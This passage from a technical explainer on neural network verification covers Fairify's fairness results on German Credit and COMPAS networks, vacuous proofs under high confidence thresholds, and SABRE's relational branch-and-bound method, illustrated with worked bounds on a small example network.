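| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | UNSAT | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | SAT | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | SAT | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | SAT | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | UNSAT | 171 minutes |

With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5, so the German Credit results exclude only ties and amount to proofs of fairness over the whole domain. Fairify produced no such proof. However, a network that seldom changes its answer is easier to prove fair, and this one is right 71% of the time, only slightly more often than a program that called every applicant in the dataset a good risk (70%).

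The COMPAS network has three labels, so the error of 0.17 applies to its results. Athavale and colleagues ran the network on one of the counterexamples and found a true confidence of 0.969. They conclude that the network is unfair with respect to ethnicity at thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and that the method cannot determine whether it is fair at thresholds in between. The network thus treats some pairs of people differently even when it is almost certain about one of them. The final proof took about 400 times as long as finding the counterexample at 0.99.

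### When a confidence threshold proves nothing

If the threshold κ is high, a network can satisfy the property simply because none of its decisions are confident enough to count. In the example network, A's largest possible margin is 0.95 and B's is 1.05, so the confidence never exceeds about 0.74. With κ = 0.75 the network passes, even though it treats people differently for 95% of the possible values of x1. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass in this way.

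One of their own results may be an example. They tested the German Credit network for global robustness at input distances from 0.001 to 1.0. With confidence thresholds below 0.7, Marabou found counterexamples, so the network uses both labels. With thresholds above 0.75, Marabou proved the property even at the larger distances. If all the inputs run from 0 to 1, as is common, a distance of 1.0 counts every pair of people in the domain as similar. Any confident decision would then have to match everyone else's label, which is impossible when both labels occur, so the property could hold only if the network's confidence never exceeded 0.75.

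An engineer can check for this by querying a single copy of the network for an input with confidence above κ. If the result is UNSAT, no such input exists and the fairness property holds vacuously.

### Splitting on the difference between the copies

The product network lets existing verifiers answer two-input queries, but those verifiers bound each copy separately. Their bounds may therefore not reflect that two similar inputs usually produce similar values throughout the network.

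Suppose each input to the example network may change by up to 0.1, and the engineer wants to know how much the margin of A over B can increase. The margin lies between −1.05 and 0.95 across the whole domain, so separate bounds on the two copies allow an increase of up to 2.0.

A relational verifier also bounds the differences between corresponding nodes. Here Δ means the value in the second copy minus the value in the first. The biases cancel, so Δz1 = Δx1 − Δx2 and Δz2 = Δx1 + Δx2. Both differences lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU may pass on all, part or none of a change, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz. The increase in the margin is Δh1 − Δh2, which is at most 0.4.

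The exact region for Δz and Δh consists of two triangles that meet at the origin. To keep the constraints linear, a verifier can enclose both triangles between two lines:

(Δz − 0.2)/2 ≤ Δh ≤ (Δz + 0.2)/2.

With these lines, the increase is at most 0.2 + (Δz1 − Δz2)/2. Since Δz1 − Δz2 equals −2·Δx2, this simplifies to 0.2 − Δx2, which is at most 0.3. This bound is still too high because the lines allow Δh to be 0.1 when Δz is 0, although two equal inputs to a ReLU always produce equal outputs.

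Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, remove this error by splitting on the sign of Δz. An ordinary split fixes the state of one ReLU in one copy. Their tool, SABRE, instead splits on which copy has the higher value at a node, so only one of the triangles remains in each case.

Splitting on the signs of Δz1 and Δz2 gives four cases in the example. If Δz1 is positive and Δz2 is negative, the margin increases by at most Δz1 − Δz2 = −2·Δx2, which is no more than 0.2. In the other three cases, at most one of the two ReLUs can raise the margin, again by no more than 0.2.

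| Method | Largest increase in the margin |
|---|---|
| Bound each copy separately | 2.0 |
| Bound the differences with intervals | 0.4 |
| Bound the differences with lines | 0.3 |
| Split on the sign of both differences | 0.2 |

The last bound is exact. Moving from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.1) raises the margin from 0.35 to 0.55. Splitting on the states of all four ReLUs could require 16 cases.

In a small example by Fukuda and colleagues, one ordinary split leaves the difference in the output between −0.15 and 0.15, while one split on a difference narrows the range to between −0.067 and 0.15. SABRE chooses which difference to split by estimating how much each one contributes to the looseness of the final bound, as some ordinary branch-and-bound verifiers do for single ReLUs.

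They tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems, using networks for ACAS Xu, handwritten digits, small colour images and traffic signs. They report that it solved more problems in less time than methods that split on individual ReLUs, and that its rule for choosing splits worked better than choosing them at random. The ACAS Xu networks have far more nodes than the few dozen that Reluplex could handle for global robustness in 2017.

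However, SABRE is incomplete. Knowing that Δz is positive does not make either ReLU linear, since Δh can still be anywhere between 0 and Δz. The search can therefore run out of differences to split while the bound is still too loose. A complete verifier would also need to split on the states of the individual ReLUs.

The method will probably help less with fairness than with global robustness, where every input difference is small. In a fairness query, most of the differences are zero, but the protected attribute can change across its full range. In the example, changing x2 from 0 to 1 changes z1 by −1 and z2 by 1, so the bounds on the differences are five times as wide as for a change of 0.1 in each input.
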